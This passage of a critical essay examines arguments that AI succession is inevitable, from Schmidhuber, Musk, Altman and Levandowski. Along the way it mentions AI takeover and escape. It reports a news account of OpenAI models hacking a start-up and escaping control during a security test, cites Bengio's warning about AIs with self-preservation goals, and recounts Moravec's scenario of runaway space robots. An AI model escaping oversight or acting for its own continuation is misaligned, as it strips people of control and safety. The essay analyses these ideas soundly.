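Schmidhuber was answering a question about malicious uses of AI when he said that nobody could stop the arms race. Armies could compete over drones for decades without anyone building an AI that chooses its own goals. Generals have good reason not to want one, since a drone with its own goals might not fight. Military competition does make AI research harder to halt, but it encourages people to build machines that are obedient as well as clever.

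Schmidhuber thinks the commercial race is mostly benign. He estimates that 5 per cent of AI research is about weapons and 95 per cent is about making people's lives easier, because companies can only sell what customers want. This is somewhat reassuring about near-term products, but it has little bearing on his long-run forecast, because no customer would pay for a machine that leaves for the asteroid belt. If the market keeps AI useful to buyers, that is also a reason to doubt that AIs will go off on their own.

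People disagree about whether states could agree to hold back. In October 2026, Hinton and 400 scientists called for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

### The Omega pattern

Schmidhuber's third argument is historical. In 2014 he found what he calls "a beautiful pattern of exponential acceleration" in the history of the universe. He starts with the 13.8 billion years since the Big Bang and divides by four, again and again, counting back each time from about 2040. He calls that year Omega, after a term of the philosopher Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. After *n* divisions, the time left before Omega is

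13.8 billion years / 4ⁿ

and he finds an important event near every mark.

| Divisions | Years before 2040 | Event he picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45 billion | Life emerges |
| 2 | 860 million | Animal-like, mobile life |
| 3 | 216 million | Mammals |
| 4 | 54 million | First primates |
| 5 | 13.5 million | First hominids |
| 6 | 3.4 million | First stone tools |
| 7 | 842,000 | Controlled fire |
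| 8 | 211,000 | Anatomically modern humans |
| 9 | 53,000 | Behaviourally modern humans |
| 10 | 13,200 | Farming and settlements |
| 11 | 3,300 | Iron Age population growth |
| 12 | 820 | Guns and rockets in China |
| 13 | 206 | Industrial revolution |
| 14 | 51 | End of the Cold War, the Web |
| 15 | 13 | Cheap AI with the power of a human brain (forecast) |

He says most of the errors are below 10 per cent. That is less impressive than it sounds. Between one mark and the next, on a scale where every division by four has the same length, a margin of 10 per cent either side covers

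ln(1.1 / 0.9) / ln 4 ≈ 0.145

of the line. An event placed at random therefore has about a one in seven chance of fitting. If there are ten events to choose from, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.855¹⁰, or about 79 per cent. With thirty it is 99 per cent, and it isn't hard to think of thirty important events between 1217 and 1834.

He also chose the divisor after looking at the results. He reports that he tried thirds, fifths and harmonic proportions, and that only quarters seemed to work.

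Schmidhuber's earlier versions of the pattern are better evidence against it than any calculation. In Lausanne in 2012, he started from the spread of modern humans 40,000 years ago and repeatedly divided by four, which gave dates of 10,000, 2,500 and 625 years before Omega. He said these were "precisely" the beginnings of civilisation, the age of the great religions and Greek science, and the Renaissance with its printing presses. When he starts from the Big Bang, the dates move to 13,200, 3,300 and 820 years before Omega, and Iron Age population growth and Chinese guns replace Greek science and the Renaissance. In 2006 he halved the intervals instead, which gave a date about 5,100 years before Omega. He matched it to writing, which he called "the most important invention of recorded history". Writing has no date in either of the later versions. All three sets of dates seem to fit because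 human history has plenty of events to match to them.

The early part of the table has a different bias. Life, animals, mammals, primates, hominids and modern humans are successively smaller groups that all include us. Smaller groups generally have more recent origins, so anyone who traces their own ancestry this way will find the steps getting shorter. An intelligent beetle could make a similar list leading to beetles. The table also omits complex cells, which appeared between the first and second marks and which most biologists would count among the great events in the history of life.

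Schmidhuber himself has made some of the best criticisms of such lists of historical events. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), he asked whether they "just reflect the human way of allocating memory space to past events". Suppose a society remembers about as much from the period two to four lifetimes ago as from the period four to eight lifetimes ago, and so on back. If its history books give each period one chapter, later chapters will cover shorter periods, and history will seem to speed up towards the present, whenever the books are written.

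He gave the example of a historian in 1525 who looked back on Western printing in about 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. The second gap is half the first, and continuing to halve the gaps gives a total of 48 + 24 + 12 + … = 96 years, so history should have converged in 1540. He also warned readers about his motives, since he wanted to witness Omega and, born in 1963, could not expect to live long past 2040.

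This is unusually candid, but he kept using the pattern. The newer version partly escapes the objection about memory, because geologists can date the fossils of the first mammals with instruments. However, dating fossils doesn't establish which events are important enough to include.

At least one forecast based on this pattern can now be checked. In a 2003 paper, *The New AI*, Schmidhuber considered only the history of computing and placed its great moments in 1623, the 1830s, the 1930s and 1990. The gaps roughly halved each time, from 200 years to 100 to 50, so he projected the next radical change for 2015, 25 years after 1990, with the rest converging on 2040. He called this a naive guess "driven by wishful thinking". Neural networks did transform AI in the 2010s, so he can claim that the date was about right. But he was confident that any upheaval would involve universal learning algorithms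 and something like his Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. In 2022 he wrote that such mathematically optimal AIs were still not practical.

The pattern also has to break at some point. After the mark for 2027, the next ones fall about three years, ten months, ten weeks and eighteen days before Omega, with infinitely many more after that, and nobody expects an industrial revolution every few days. Schmidhuber suggests that "human-dominated history" may end, and tells readers to take it all with a grain of salt. The arithmetic gives no reason to expect that outcome over another, such as a war or a long period in which little happens.

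Schmidhuber also cites a much better trend, the price of computing, which he estimates has fallen tenfold every five years since 1941. The price falls because engineers improve chips and customers pay for them, and he expects physical limits to end the trend within a few centuries. This trend gives some reason to expect that very powerful machines will be affordable. The Omega pattern has no known cause, so even a perfect fit would give no reason to think that people couldn't depart from it.

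### Why he is not worried

Pride is one of Schmidhuber's reasons for calm. He told the 2017 summit that people could "feel beauty in being part of this grander process", and that it was a privilege to witness the start of something comparable to the origin of life. He also said that the universe "wants to become intelligent". This appeal to cosmic history closely resembles Sutton's and is open to the same objection.

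His other main reason is that AIs won't care much about us. He told BCG that most beings are interested in those like themselves, because they can work with or compete against them. Politicians watch other politicians, frogs are interested in other frogs, and he expects superintelligent AIs to be interested in other superintelligent AIs. People are smarter than ants but haven't set out to kill them, and he pointed out that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans.

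An indifferent AI could still harm humans, however. About two in five amphibian species are at risk of extinction, mainly because people have cleared or drained their habitats, though hardly any of those people were hostile to frogs. Ants have done better because they are tiny and can live almost anywhere, which is less true of humans.

Moravec had imagined something close to Schmidhuber's robot factories in his 1995 remarks to Wired, according to Elon University. In his scenario, a company goes bankrupt and leaves its research division in space unsupervised. The robots become "superintelligent wildlife" and turn all the local materials into machines, which creates a serious problem for the humans living in comfortable retirement on Earth. The threat comes from competition for materials rather than hatred. Even if most resources are elsewhere, Earth's would still have some value to the robots.

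Schmidhuber replies that AIs will be curious about life. According to VoiceRank's description of his Machine Learning Street Talk interview, he argued that AI scientists will be fascinated by their own origins and will want to protect life. This is a better reason than indifference, but by his own account the curiosity may not last. In *Falling Walls* he wrote that some AIs will stay fascinated with life "at least as long as they don't fully understand it". In a 2018 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said they would lose interest once they understood life, as anyone does.

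His theory of curiosity implies the same thing. He explained in Lausanne that a curious machine gets its reward from finding regularities that let it store its experience more compactly:

reward = bits needed before the discovery − bits needed after it

A machine that compresses its record of an animal's behaviour from 1,000 bits to 800 earns a reward of 200. When it can't compress the record any further, the reward is zero and it turns to something else. Life may be so complicated that the machine never reaches that point. But a machine can be curious about an animal without being kind to it, just as biologists are very interested in mice and dissect many of them.

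Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, takes nearly the opposite view. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could bring humanity closer to extinction. An AI that wanted to go on existing would have to take an interest in humans, even if it found them dull, because they could switch it off or build a rival to it. People can ignore ants because ants pose no such threat. Schmidhuber's comparison might hold once AIs are spread across the solar system and out of reach, but they would first have to get through a period of depending on power stations and chip factories run by people.

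## Elon Musk's "biological bootloader", 2014 to 2026

Elon Musk was frightened of AI succession at first, whereas Sutton and Schmidhuber have been fairly cheerful about it for as long as they have talked about it. In 2014 Musk hoped that humanity was more than a "biological boot loader" for superintelligence, and in October 2026 he described what success would look like for a boot loader. His forecast hardly changed, but his attitude did, and he went from warning about powerful AI to building it. He runs the carmaker Tesla, which is developing humanoid robots, and the rocket company SpaceX, which now includes his AI company xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok.

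### What a bootloader does

When you switch on a computer, its working memory is empty. The operating system, such as Windows, is still on the disk and can't load itself because it isn't running. A small program called the bootloader runs first. It finds the operating system, copies it into working memory and gives it control. The bootloader is then no longer active. Arena's *The Silicon Man*, an essay about Musk's phrase, points out that the computer doesn't necessarily delete it.

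Musk compares humanity to the small program that loads an operating system, and superintelligence to the operating system. The comparison implies that control will pass to AI. It also hints that bringing this about is humanity's purpose, since nobody writes a bootloader for its own sake. Arena argues that humans could be for building superintelligence in the same sense that a finch's curved beak is for cracking nuts, even though nobody designed the beak. But finches have curved beaks because cracking nuts helped earlier finches survive, and none of our ancestors survived by building a superintelligence.

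A computer also needs its bootloader every time it restarts, so a machine that has lost it can't start again after a power cut. Musk made a similar point in May 2024, in a conversation with the financier Michael Milken. Nordot quotes him as saying that biological intelligence could serve "as a backstop, as a buffer of intelligence", even though almost all intelligence would be digital. That role would give an AI a practical reason to keep some people around, at least until robots could repair a power station without human help.

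### From fear to fatalism

On 3 August 2014 Musk tweeted, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was unfortunately "increasingly probable". Arena traces his worry to a 2012 conversation with Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind. Musk said that a colony on Mars would keep civilisation going if a catastrophe struck the Earth. Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow people to Mars and kill them, and Musk had no answer. By several accounts Musk also quarrelled with Larry Page, a founder of Google, over whether it would matter if machines replaced people. In 2015 Musk helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which by then owned DeepMind.

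During these years he also warned politicians about AI, including President Obama, members of Congress and a meeting of all 50 state governors. According to Fortune (2023), he later said he had used his only one-to-one meeting with Obama to argue for AI regulation instead of promoting his companies. He wanted the government to set up a committee to learn about AI before anyone wrote rules for it.

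On 7 September 2018 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that this had been "futile", though he had "tried for years", according to The Singju Post's transcript. He said AI worried him less than it used to, mostly because he had taken a more "fatalistic attitude". He repeated the bootloader phrase, which Sam Altman, another founder of OpenAI, had borrowed the year before. Musk thought the future could be terrible or great, and was sure only that humans would not control it.

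Musk recommended that humans merge with AI: "If you can't beat it, join it." He described the mind as having two layers, the limbic system, which supplies drives and emotions, and the cortex, which does the thinking. AI, he said, could become a third. People already have something like this third layer in their phones, but they communicate with it through their thumbs, which is very slow. His company Neuralink was working on a much faster connection to the brain. If billions of people had one, Musk said, the future would be the sum of what they all wanted. He also told Axios that humans must merge with machines to overcome the threat from AI.

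A faster connection wouldn't determine whether the person or the AI is in control, since the AI could use it to influence the person as easily as the person could use it to instruct the AI. Musk did offer one reason for hope when he told Rogan that the cortex has most of the computing power but uses it mainly to keep the limbic system happy. If he is right, a more intelligent system already serves a much less intelligent one in every human brain. But an AI on a server might be able to operate without the person, whereas the cortex can't separate from the limbic system.

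### From critic to competitor

In March 2023 Musk signed the open letter calling for a pause. In July he launched xAI, a move that Pastis (2023) contrasted with his long record of criticizing the technology. According to Shin (2023), he explained in a live broadcast on Twitter that he thought a smarter AI would be less likely to wipe out humanity, because it would find people interesting.

On 2 April 2025 Musk reused his old phrase, writing that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". Unlike his earlier statement, this one did not express hope that the idea was wrong or include the word "unfortunately". Arena reads the post as a sign that Musk had given up after a decade of trying to reconcile his plans for humanity with the arrival of superintelligence.

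That July, at the launch of the model Grok 4, he said he would like to be alive to see what AI did even if it turned out badly for humanity (Hetzner, 2025). Many people would share his curiosity, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to accept that outcome.

### Along for the ride

Patel and John Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, interviewed Musk in February 2026. Patel asked why the danger from AI wouldn't go to Mars too if Grok was on the ship, which was roughly the question Hassabis had asked fourteen years earlier. This time Musk answered that he wasn't sure AI was the main risk he worried about. He said the important thing was for intelligence and consciousness to continue, "ideally" with human intelligence included. Patel checked whether he meant that the AIs on Mars would continue the journey even if something happened to the humans. "Yeah," said Musk. "To be fair,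 I'm very pro-human." He wanted to make sure that humans were "along for the ride".

This exchange is the best evidence that Musk's values have changed along with his mood. In 2012 he saw an AI that outlived humanity on Mars as the flaw in his plan, but in 2026 he considered it an acceptable result, though not his preferred one.

Musk expected AI to exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years. If humans ended up with about 1 per cent of the total, he found it "difficult to imagine" that they would be in charge. He thought people could still try to give AI good values, and he proposed basing them on xAI's mission, which is to understand the universe. He argued that an AI with that mission has to be curious, and that a curious AI will keep humanity going to see what becomes of it. He considered Mars less interesting than humanity because it is mostly rocks. By his reasoning,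 killing everyone would free enough material for only a few more robots, and the AI would lose what it might have learned from watching people.

Patel replied that humans may be more interesting than rocks but not more interesting than whatever an AI could make out of them. He added that humans also want to understand the universe, yet they haven't helped chimpanzees to spread. Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but had set up protected zones for them instead. When Patel asked whether that was the best outcome for humans, Musk said that Grok would care about expanding human civilisation and that he would remind it who its daddy was. He acknowledged that all this was a matter of probabilities.

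Musk's theory has the same weakness as Schmidhuber's reliance on curiosity, and a second one. An AI might satisfy most of its curiosity about humans by studying a few thousand people in a reserve, so it could follow its mission faithfully and still let nearly everyone else die out.

### The stop button

Musk told the Moonshots podcast that humans would become a "microscopic minority" of all intelligence, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk Says AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence* (2026). In a July interview, he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years, according to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). "I can't see any way to really stop this incredible momentum," he said. He added that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was incredible abundance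 for all. Minton Beddoes suggested that he had decided it was inevitable and was hoping for the best. "Yes, pretty much," he said. "Let's enjoy the ride."

Musk's remark about the button matters more than the one about momentum, because saying that a button shouldn't be pressed requires a reason that would hold even if AI could easily be stopped. His reason was the prospect of abundance, so he has a case for welcoming AI that is separate from his claim that it can't be stopped.

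Musk's case isn't a good one as he stated it. The most likely outcome of Russian roulette, with one bullet in six chambers, is that the player lives. The chance of dying is about 17 per cent, and Minton Beddoes had just reminded Musk that he used to put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. He answered that the risk was "not zero". Somebody might rationally accept a large risk for a prize as large as abundance if there were no other way to get it. But pressing a stop button need not end development permanently. Developers who paused for ten years to make AI safer would delay the abundance by ten years, and most of it would still be there.

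Asked again about the 10 to 20 per cent, Musk neither repeated the figure nor withdrew it. He said that in the long run we're all dead, and that if the universe ends in heat death, when nothing more happens, then life is all about the journey. He had told Rogan the same thing in 2018. The heat death of the universe would be an equally good reason to ignore any other danger. Minton Beddoes asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of blowing up. "Yes, but you can't do anything about it," he said, although a rocket launch can be postponed.

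Musk recorded the interview the day before OpenAI revealed that some of its models had hacked a start-up and escaped human control during a security test, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026).

### The post of 5 October 2026

The post that caused the most alarm was Musk's reply to an X user who had remarked that he was already writing about "SI", or superintelligence, in 2014. Musk answered that propagating superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) described the reply as recasting his old warning and noted that he still had concerns about safety.

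Others were less calm, and Torres (2026) collected several of their reactions in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote that Musk had torn off his mask and that his endgame was finally clear. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, called the post terrifying and wrote that the "richest man in the world is ready to replace humans with machines". Dean Ball, who works at Musk's competitor OpenAI, summarized the claim as saying that people are building a successor species, and asked another user whether he thought Musk was right.

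Torres discusses the post under the heading "Replacement or Disempowerment?", and it can be read either way.

On the first reading, AI replaces humans altogether. In software, a success condition is a test that shows whether a program has worked. A bootloader passes if the operating system starts, whatever happens to the bootloader. Musk named the spread of superintelligence as the test and didn't mention people. If he meant the image literally, a galaxy full of machines with no humans would count as a great success.

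On the second reading, humans survive beside AI but no longer run things. Musk wrote "a" success condition, which leaves room for others, and an idle bootloader usually stays on the disk. This reading fits what he said before and after the post. He had told Patel that he wanted humans to be there, but added that most of what colonises the galaxy would be robots. According to a Chinese account on the site Huxiu, two weeks after the post he told his biographer Walter Isaacson in a podcast that humans under superintelligence would be like chimpanzees in a nature reserve, observed from a distance by the AI but not actively ruled.

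The February interview suggests how the two fit together. Musk seems to prefer a future with both humans and AI to one with AI alone, and to prefer AI alone to a dead universe. If so, Marcus overstated the case, because someone can count an outcome as a success without being ready to bring it about. But Marcus was right on an important point, since most people would call a future in which everyone had died a failure, whatever the machines achieved, and Musk apparently wouldn't.

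Musk's 2018 plan for Neuralink, to merge humans with AI, falls under what Torres calls transformation, not replacement. His October post didn't mention a merge. Humans lose control on either reading, but whether they are transformed or replaced matters greatly to them, and Musk could easily have said which he meant.

### The argument behind the phrase

A metaphor isn't an argument, but Musk has given three reasons for thinking that this one fits.

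The oldest is a trend. Digital intelligence is growing much faster than biological intelligence, so the human share of the total is shrinking. If *H* stands for all human intelligence and *A* for all artificial intelligence, the share is

H / (H + A)

which is a half when the two are equal and 1 per cent when *A* is 99 times *H*. Getting from the first point to the second takes about 6.6 doublings. Musk told The Economist that AI might pass the human total in about five years and that humans would probably lose control within ten. If they lose it when their share falls to about 1 per cent, machine intelligence has to double every nine months or so in between. That is quick, though not ridiculous for such a young industry.

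The trouble lies in what he is adding up. Nobody has a unit of intelligence that applies to both a chatbot and a grandmother. With Patel, Musk spoke of petawatts, a measure of power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 8.3 billion of them use

20 W × 8.3 billion ≈ 166 gigawatts

or about a third of the average electricity use of the United States. By this measure, any 166 gigawatts of computer chips would equal humanity, however badly they thought. A better chip that did the same thinking on half the power would count as half as intelligent. If Sutton's company ever builds its 20-watt mind, it will barely register.

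The trend might still hold with a better unit. Musk usually adds the condition "if current trends continue", which requires companies to keep buying chips and building power stations. He told Patel that he hopes to launch solar-powered AI satellites from a factory on the Moon, so when he predicts how much of the world's intelligence will be digital, he is partly predicting his own companies' business.

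His second reason is a comparison with chimpanzees. He told Minton Beddoes that the gap between AI and humans would be vastly greater than the gap between humans and chimpanzees, and that nobody can imagine chimpanzees in charge. Like Sutton, he infers power from intelligence. In 2018 he asked Rogan how much people think about chimpanzees and answered, "Not much." But he also uses the comparison to reassure people, because humans protect some chimpanzees.

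The third reason is that he tried to slow AI down and failed. It is the weakest of the three, but the only one directly relevant to whether people could prevent the outcome.

Suppose you start out thinking there is an even chance that no joint action could stop AI. If that is true, Musk was bound to fail. If it is false, he would probably have failed anyway, because a lone campaigner who asks several branches of government to restrain a promising industry usually does. Say that his chance of failure in that case was 95 per cent. After learning that he failed, you should put the chance that AI is unstoppable at

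0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

so his failure has moved you by one percentage point. Perhaps Musk's fame and money gave him a better chance than that. If you think he had one chance in three of succeeding, the answer rises to 60 per cent, which is still a long way from inevitable. And he made most of these attempts when few politicians had seen an AI do anything more alarming than win at Go.

Musk told Rogan that carmakers fought off seat belt rules for more than a decade, despite overwhelming evidence, before regulators insisted on them. He concluded that regulation is too slow for AI, since ten years after it becomes dangerous will be too late. This is a better argument than the one about futility, but it supports regulating early. Asked whether people might listen in future, he said, "Maybe they will. So far they haven't." In 2023, Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to examine advanced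 models, similar to the committee he had asked for.

When Musk said that he didn't have the power to regulate other companies, Rogan suggested that the companies could agree among themselves, as people have agreed not to dump toxic waste in the ocean. The possibility of such an agreement separates weak inevitability from strong, but Musk never answered the suggestion.

By October 2026 Musk was stating his claim more carefully. According to the account on Huxiu, he told Isaacson that no one could halt the AI race alone. That is almost word for word the claim of weak inevitability, and his own experience can't support a stronger one.

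### Why he builds it

The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observed that Musk's decision to look on the bright side "conveniently serves his own interests". SpaceX is developing AI to do office work, Tesla is making robots for physical work, and Musk wants to power all of this from space. He would lose a great deal if governments stopped AI development. That makes his word poor evidence that stopping is impossible, especially when he is addressing 240 million followers who might otherwise call for a stop. His forecast could still be right, and he was predicting much the same thing before he had an AI company to promote.

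Musk has explained his AI companies in different ways over the years. He said OpenAI would balance Google, and xAI would build a curious AI that liked having people around. In July 2026 he told Minton Beddoes that founding OpenAI, from which the AI company Anthropic later split off, had unintentionally sped up AI. He concluded that "all roads lead to acceleration", so he could either be sad about it or "join the club". Founding an AI company unsurprisingly led to more AI, but that reveals little about what a treaty would have done. If anything, his account shows that one person's decisions can change the pace, though it is easier to push an industry in the direction it is already heading.

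He told Isaacson, more seriously, that since no individual can stop the race, he would rather take part and perhaps steer it than watch. This could justify building AI even if succession is only weakly inevitable, provided that his company does steer the race, and does more good by steering than harm by adding another competitor. The signs are not encouraging. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, wrote that xAI's former safety team had left, and that Musk responded by dismissing such teams as powerless and saying that safety was everyone's job.

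In the same conversation, according to Huxiu, Musk worried that an AI trained on data full of stories about machines destroying humanity might learn their hostility, and he wanted technologists to give it more hopeful ones. If he is right, the future depends partly on what people write about it, which is hard to reconcile with "inexorable progress".

He has also started to propose the kind of joint action that Rogan suggested in 2018. He told The Economist that the leading AI companies, including Chinese ones, should have a week or two to inspect each other's models before release. Fortune reported that he also wanted them to hold a call every few weeks about safety and security, with the government stepping in only if a company ignored a problem the others had found. He was even prepared to talk to Sam Altman. Inspecting models is a much smaller step than agreeing not to build them, but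 it would still require rivals to trust each other with their most valuable secrets, which Musk evidently thinks they could do.

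## Sam Altman's merge and Anthony Levandowski's peaceful transition

Before Musk told Joe Rogan that people who can't beat AI should join it, two other Silicon Valley founders had offered versions of the same advice, within a few weeks of each other in late 2017. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, wanted people to merge with the machines. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber, wanted people to befriend them and had set up a church for that purpose. Neither spent long on whether superhuman AI would arrive, and both were more interested in how humans would live with it.

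### What Altman argued

Altman wrote in his December 2017 blog post *The Merge* that people in Silicon Valley liked to guess the year humans and machines would merge, and that most guesses fell between 2025 and 2075. He thought the merge had already begun, because phones control what people do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines determine what they think. He wrote that people then improve the algorithms, which change people further, and that this cycle "probably cannot be stopped".

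Altman was more certain about what comes next, writing that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces are all "going to happen" unless people destroy themselves first.

1. Scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics prevent them.
2. Only arrogance and a lack of imagination make people assume that they will never build anything smarter than themselves.
3. Superhuman AI will therefore come, and probably sooner than most people think, because computer hardware and the number of smart people working on AI are both growing exponentially.
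4. Two species that both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict.
5. Humans can avoid the conflict by merging with AI. Otherwise they will be its bootloader and fade into a side branch of evolution.

Altman ended by asking the whole world to take the matter more seriously: "Worldwide coordination doesn't happen quickly, and we need it for this."

Altman's rule about physics is very hard to test, because if physics allows an advance that nobody has made, he can always say that it hasn't happened yet. The rule also fails to distinguish learning how to do something from doing it. Physics allows a railway tunnel from Ireland to Newfoundland, and engineers know a good deal about tunnels, but nobody has dug one because it would cost too much. Superhuman AI is much more tempting than the tunnel, but that depends on what people want, which can change, rather than on physics.

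The remark about arrogance counts against the view that a smarter machine is impossible, but not against the view that humans could build one and should decide not to.

Altman's reason for expecting AI soon was that "double exponential functions get away from you fast". Two exponential trends multiplied together make only an ordinary exponential. If computing power doubles every two years and the number of researchers does too, their product doubles every year:

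2^(t/2) × 2^(t/2) = 2^t

Doubling every year gives 2, 4, 8 and 16 after one, two, three and four years. A true double exponential, 2^(2^t), gives 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, which would require the rate of improvement itself to keep rising exponentially. Altman wrote that AI was working out how to build better chips, which might raise the rate, but he didn't connect this to his calculation. Ordinary exponential growth would still be alarming. Part of that growth comes from people deciding to work on AI, and Altman was recruiting them.

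Altman gave a better reason six years later in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written with his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They wrote that superintelligence gets cheaper to build each year and that more groups are trying to build it. Stopping them all, they argued, would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might not work. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a later essay sympathetic to merging, similarly argues that limits on AI would require surveillance and coercion.

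This changes the claim that AI cannot be stopped into the claim that stopping it would demand too much, which someone could answer by finding a less demanding method. Altman and his colleagues nearly did so in the same document. They proposed an international agency to inspect the largest AI projects, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, and suggested that it could track computing power and energy use. They also raised the idea of a yearly limit on how fast AI capabilities may grow. Inspectors who could enforce a low limit could perhaps enforce a limit of zero, though companies would have more reason to cheat.

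### Fade away or merge

Altman guessed that humans would either fade away or work out what a successful merge looks like. In the same post, he also expected genetic enhancement, which is a third possibility because people who raised their intelligence by editing genes wouldn't have merged with a machine. A gene-edited baby would take about twenty years to grow up, so this could help only if superhuman AI were decades away.

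People might also keep AI as a tool that does superhuman work in medicine or mathematics while humans decide what the work is for, or they might delay superintelligence. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researchers largely share Altman's forecast, because they don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but they recommend using the delay to prepare.

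Altman could reply that some of these futures are merges too. He wrote that a merge might mean electrodes in the brain, or that "we could all just become really close friends with a chatbot". If the term is that broad, the two options cover nearly everything, but recommending a merge no longer means recommending any particular future, because people could be close friends with a chatbot whether they ran the world or had no say in it.

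Altman also uses "merge" in the post for both people's dependence on their phones, which has already begun, and the future he hopes for, "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". In a footnote he wrote that the existing merge had made him angry and unhappy more often, and that he could only wistfully remember having an attention span. It is not obvious that more phones and better feeds would lead from this to the future he hopes for. He also wrote that he had been extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to fight it, so he had slowed the merge a little, at least in his own case.

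Altman has since proposed one of the missing options himself. In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) called for an international body that could slow the most advanced AI development when needed. In November, he and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). He hasn't given up on merging, however. In January 2026, OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, his brain-interface company, according to *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026).

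### Whether a merge would prevent the conflict

Altman prefers a merge because he expects rival species to fight and thinks being on the same team would prevent it. This argument assumes that an AI would want to dominate the planet, which depends on how people build it. It also assumes that joining two groups removes the rivalry, but humans are already one species and have fought one another throughout their history. If a few million people merged with AI and eight billion didn't, the merged humans would be a new group with its own interests, and everyone else might have more to fear from them than from software.

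A merge also needs two willing parties. *We're not in the merge* (Hudson, 2017), a reply to Altman, noted the assumption that "the machines will want to bring us with them". A large company that buys a small one usually wants its patents or customers, but Altman didn't say what a superhuman AI would want from a human brain. He even suggested that such an AI might find the differences between humans and bonobos hardly worth discussing, which would give it little reason to merge with humans.

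The best answer is that people should merge with machines before the machines can refuse. *Humanity's Next Leap* recommends speeding up the fusion of humans and machines because its author finds it hard to see how people will otherwise keep control of the world. The merge is then a way to keep power, and it would be worth considering even if nothing about AI were inevitable. It would also require implants to improve faster than AI does.

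### Way of the Future

Levandowski set up his church, Way of the Future, in 2015. Its papers gave its purpose as "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Few people had heard of it until 2017, when Google's self-driving car company, Waymo, was suing Uber over trade secrets that Levandowski had allegedly taken when he left. That November he explained his beliefs to Mark Harris of WIRED in a three-hour interview, which several other outlets quoted at length.

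According to Gizmodo, Levandowski said most people would dismiss a computer smarter than a human as science fiction. "Actually, it's inevitable," he said. "It's guaranteed to happen." He gave no date beyond "not next week or next year", according to Business Insider's *Ex-Google executive Anthony Levandowski is founding a church*.

Patheos' *The Church of Artificial Intelligence Develops Its Theology* (2017) quotes Levandowski as saying that humans are in charge of the planet because they are smarter than other animals and can build tools and apply rules. He argued that if something much smarter comes along, it will take charge instead. He wanted a "peaceful, serene transition of control of the planet from humans to whatever", and he wanted the "whatever" to know who had helped it. He hoped it would treat humans as "beloved elders" and let them keep some rights.

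Like Sutton and Musk, Levandowski infers power from intelligence, but he also thinks tools and rules helped put humans in charge. A very intelligent machine that people never allowed to build tools would lack one of those advantages. In Gizmodo's quotation, he uses "inevitable" only for a computer becoming smarter than a human. He said just as flatly that a change of rulers would follow, but his only argument for that is the comparison with animals.

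Levandowski's church seems to have been less sure that machines would rule alone. According to a forum post, *Ex-Google exec is starting his own A.I. church*, its website described a transition from people being in charge to people and machines sharing control, which is close to what Altman wanted.

### Pets and livestock

Levandowski asked Harris, "Do you want to be a pet or livestock?" He said people give pets food, grooming and medical care, but treat an animal that bites and barks at them less well. He thought chaining a superhuman AI was pointless because it would be stronger than any chain. He didn't expect it to be friendly "when the tables are turned" if people had been aggressive towards it.

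The comparison doesn't support his advice. Sheep and dairy cows rarely bite anyone, and farmers have bred them for docility over thousands of years. A pig can be as affectionate as a dog. Whether people keep an animal as a pet or eat it depends mainly on what they want from it, however well it behaves. Levandowski is right that people shoot animals that attack them. So the history of animals gives humans a reason not to start a fight they are certain to lose, but little reason to expect a reward for being helpful.

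Gizmodo's writer wanted to be neither a pet nor livestock, and wasn't convinced that it was too late to avoid both.

Another problem with hoping for a reward is that, once the AI is in charge, it will keep the benefit of past help whether or not it rewards anyone. People return old favours because they feel grateful or want a reputation for being reliable. A superhuman AI would do so only if it had something like gratitude or still needed allies. Whether it felt grateful would depend on how its developers had trained it, so working on that training would be a better way to seek its gratitude than joining the congregation.

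Levandowski told Harris that the AI would decide how it evolved, and that people could decide only how to act around it. But he also said that "we're in the process of raising a god" and should think about how to do it properly. If how people raise the AI makes a difference, they have some influence over whether it rules them and what sort of ruler it is.

In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, compares Levandowski's church to Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from the internet forum LessWrong in which a future AI tortures everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help create it. Levandowski's version is much gentler, but in both cases people serve a being that doesn't exist yet because of what it might do to them later. The Patheos article likens this to idol worship, in which people make a god and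 then try to placate it.

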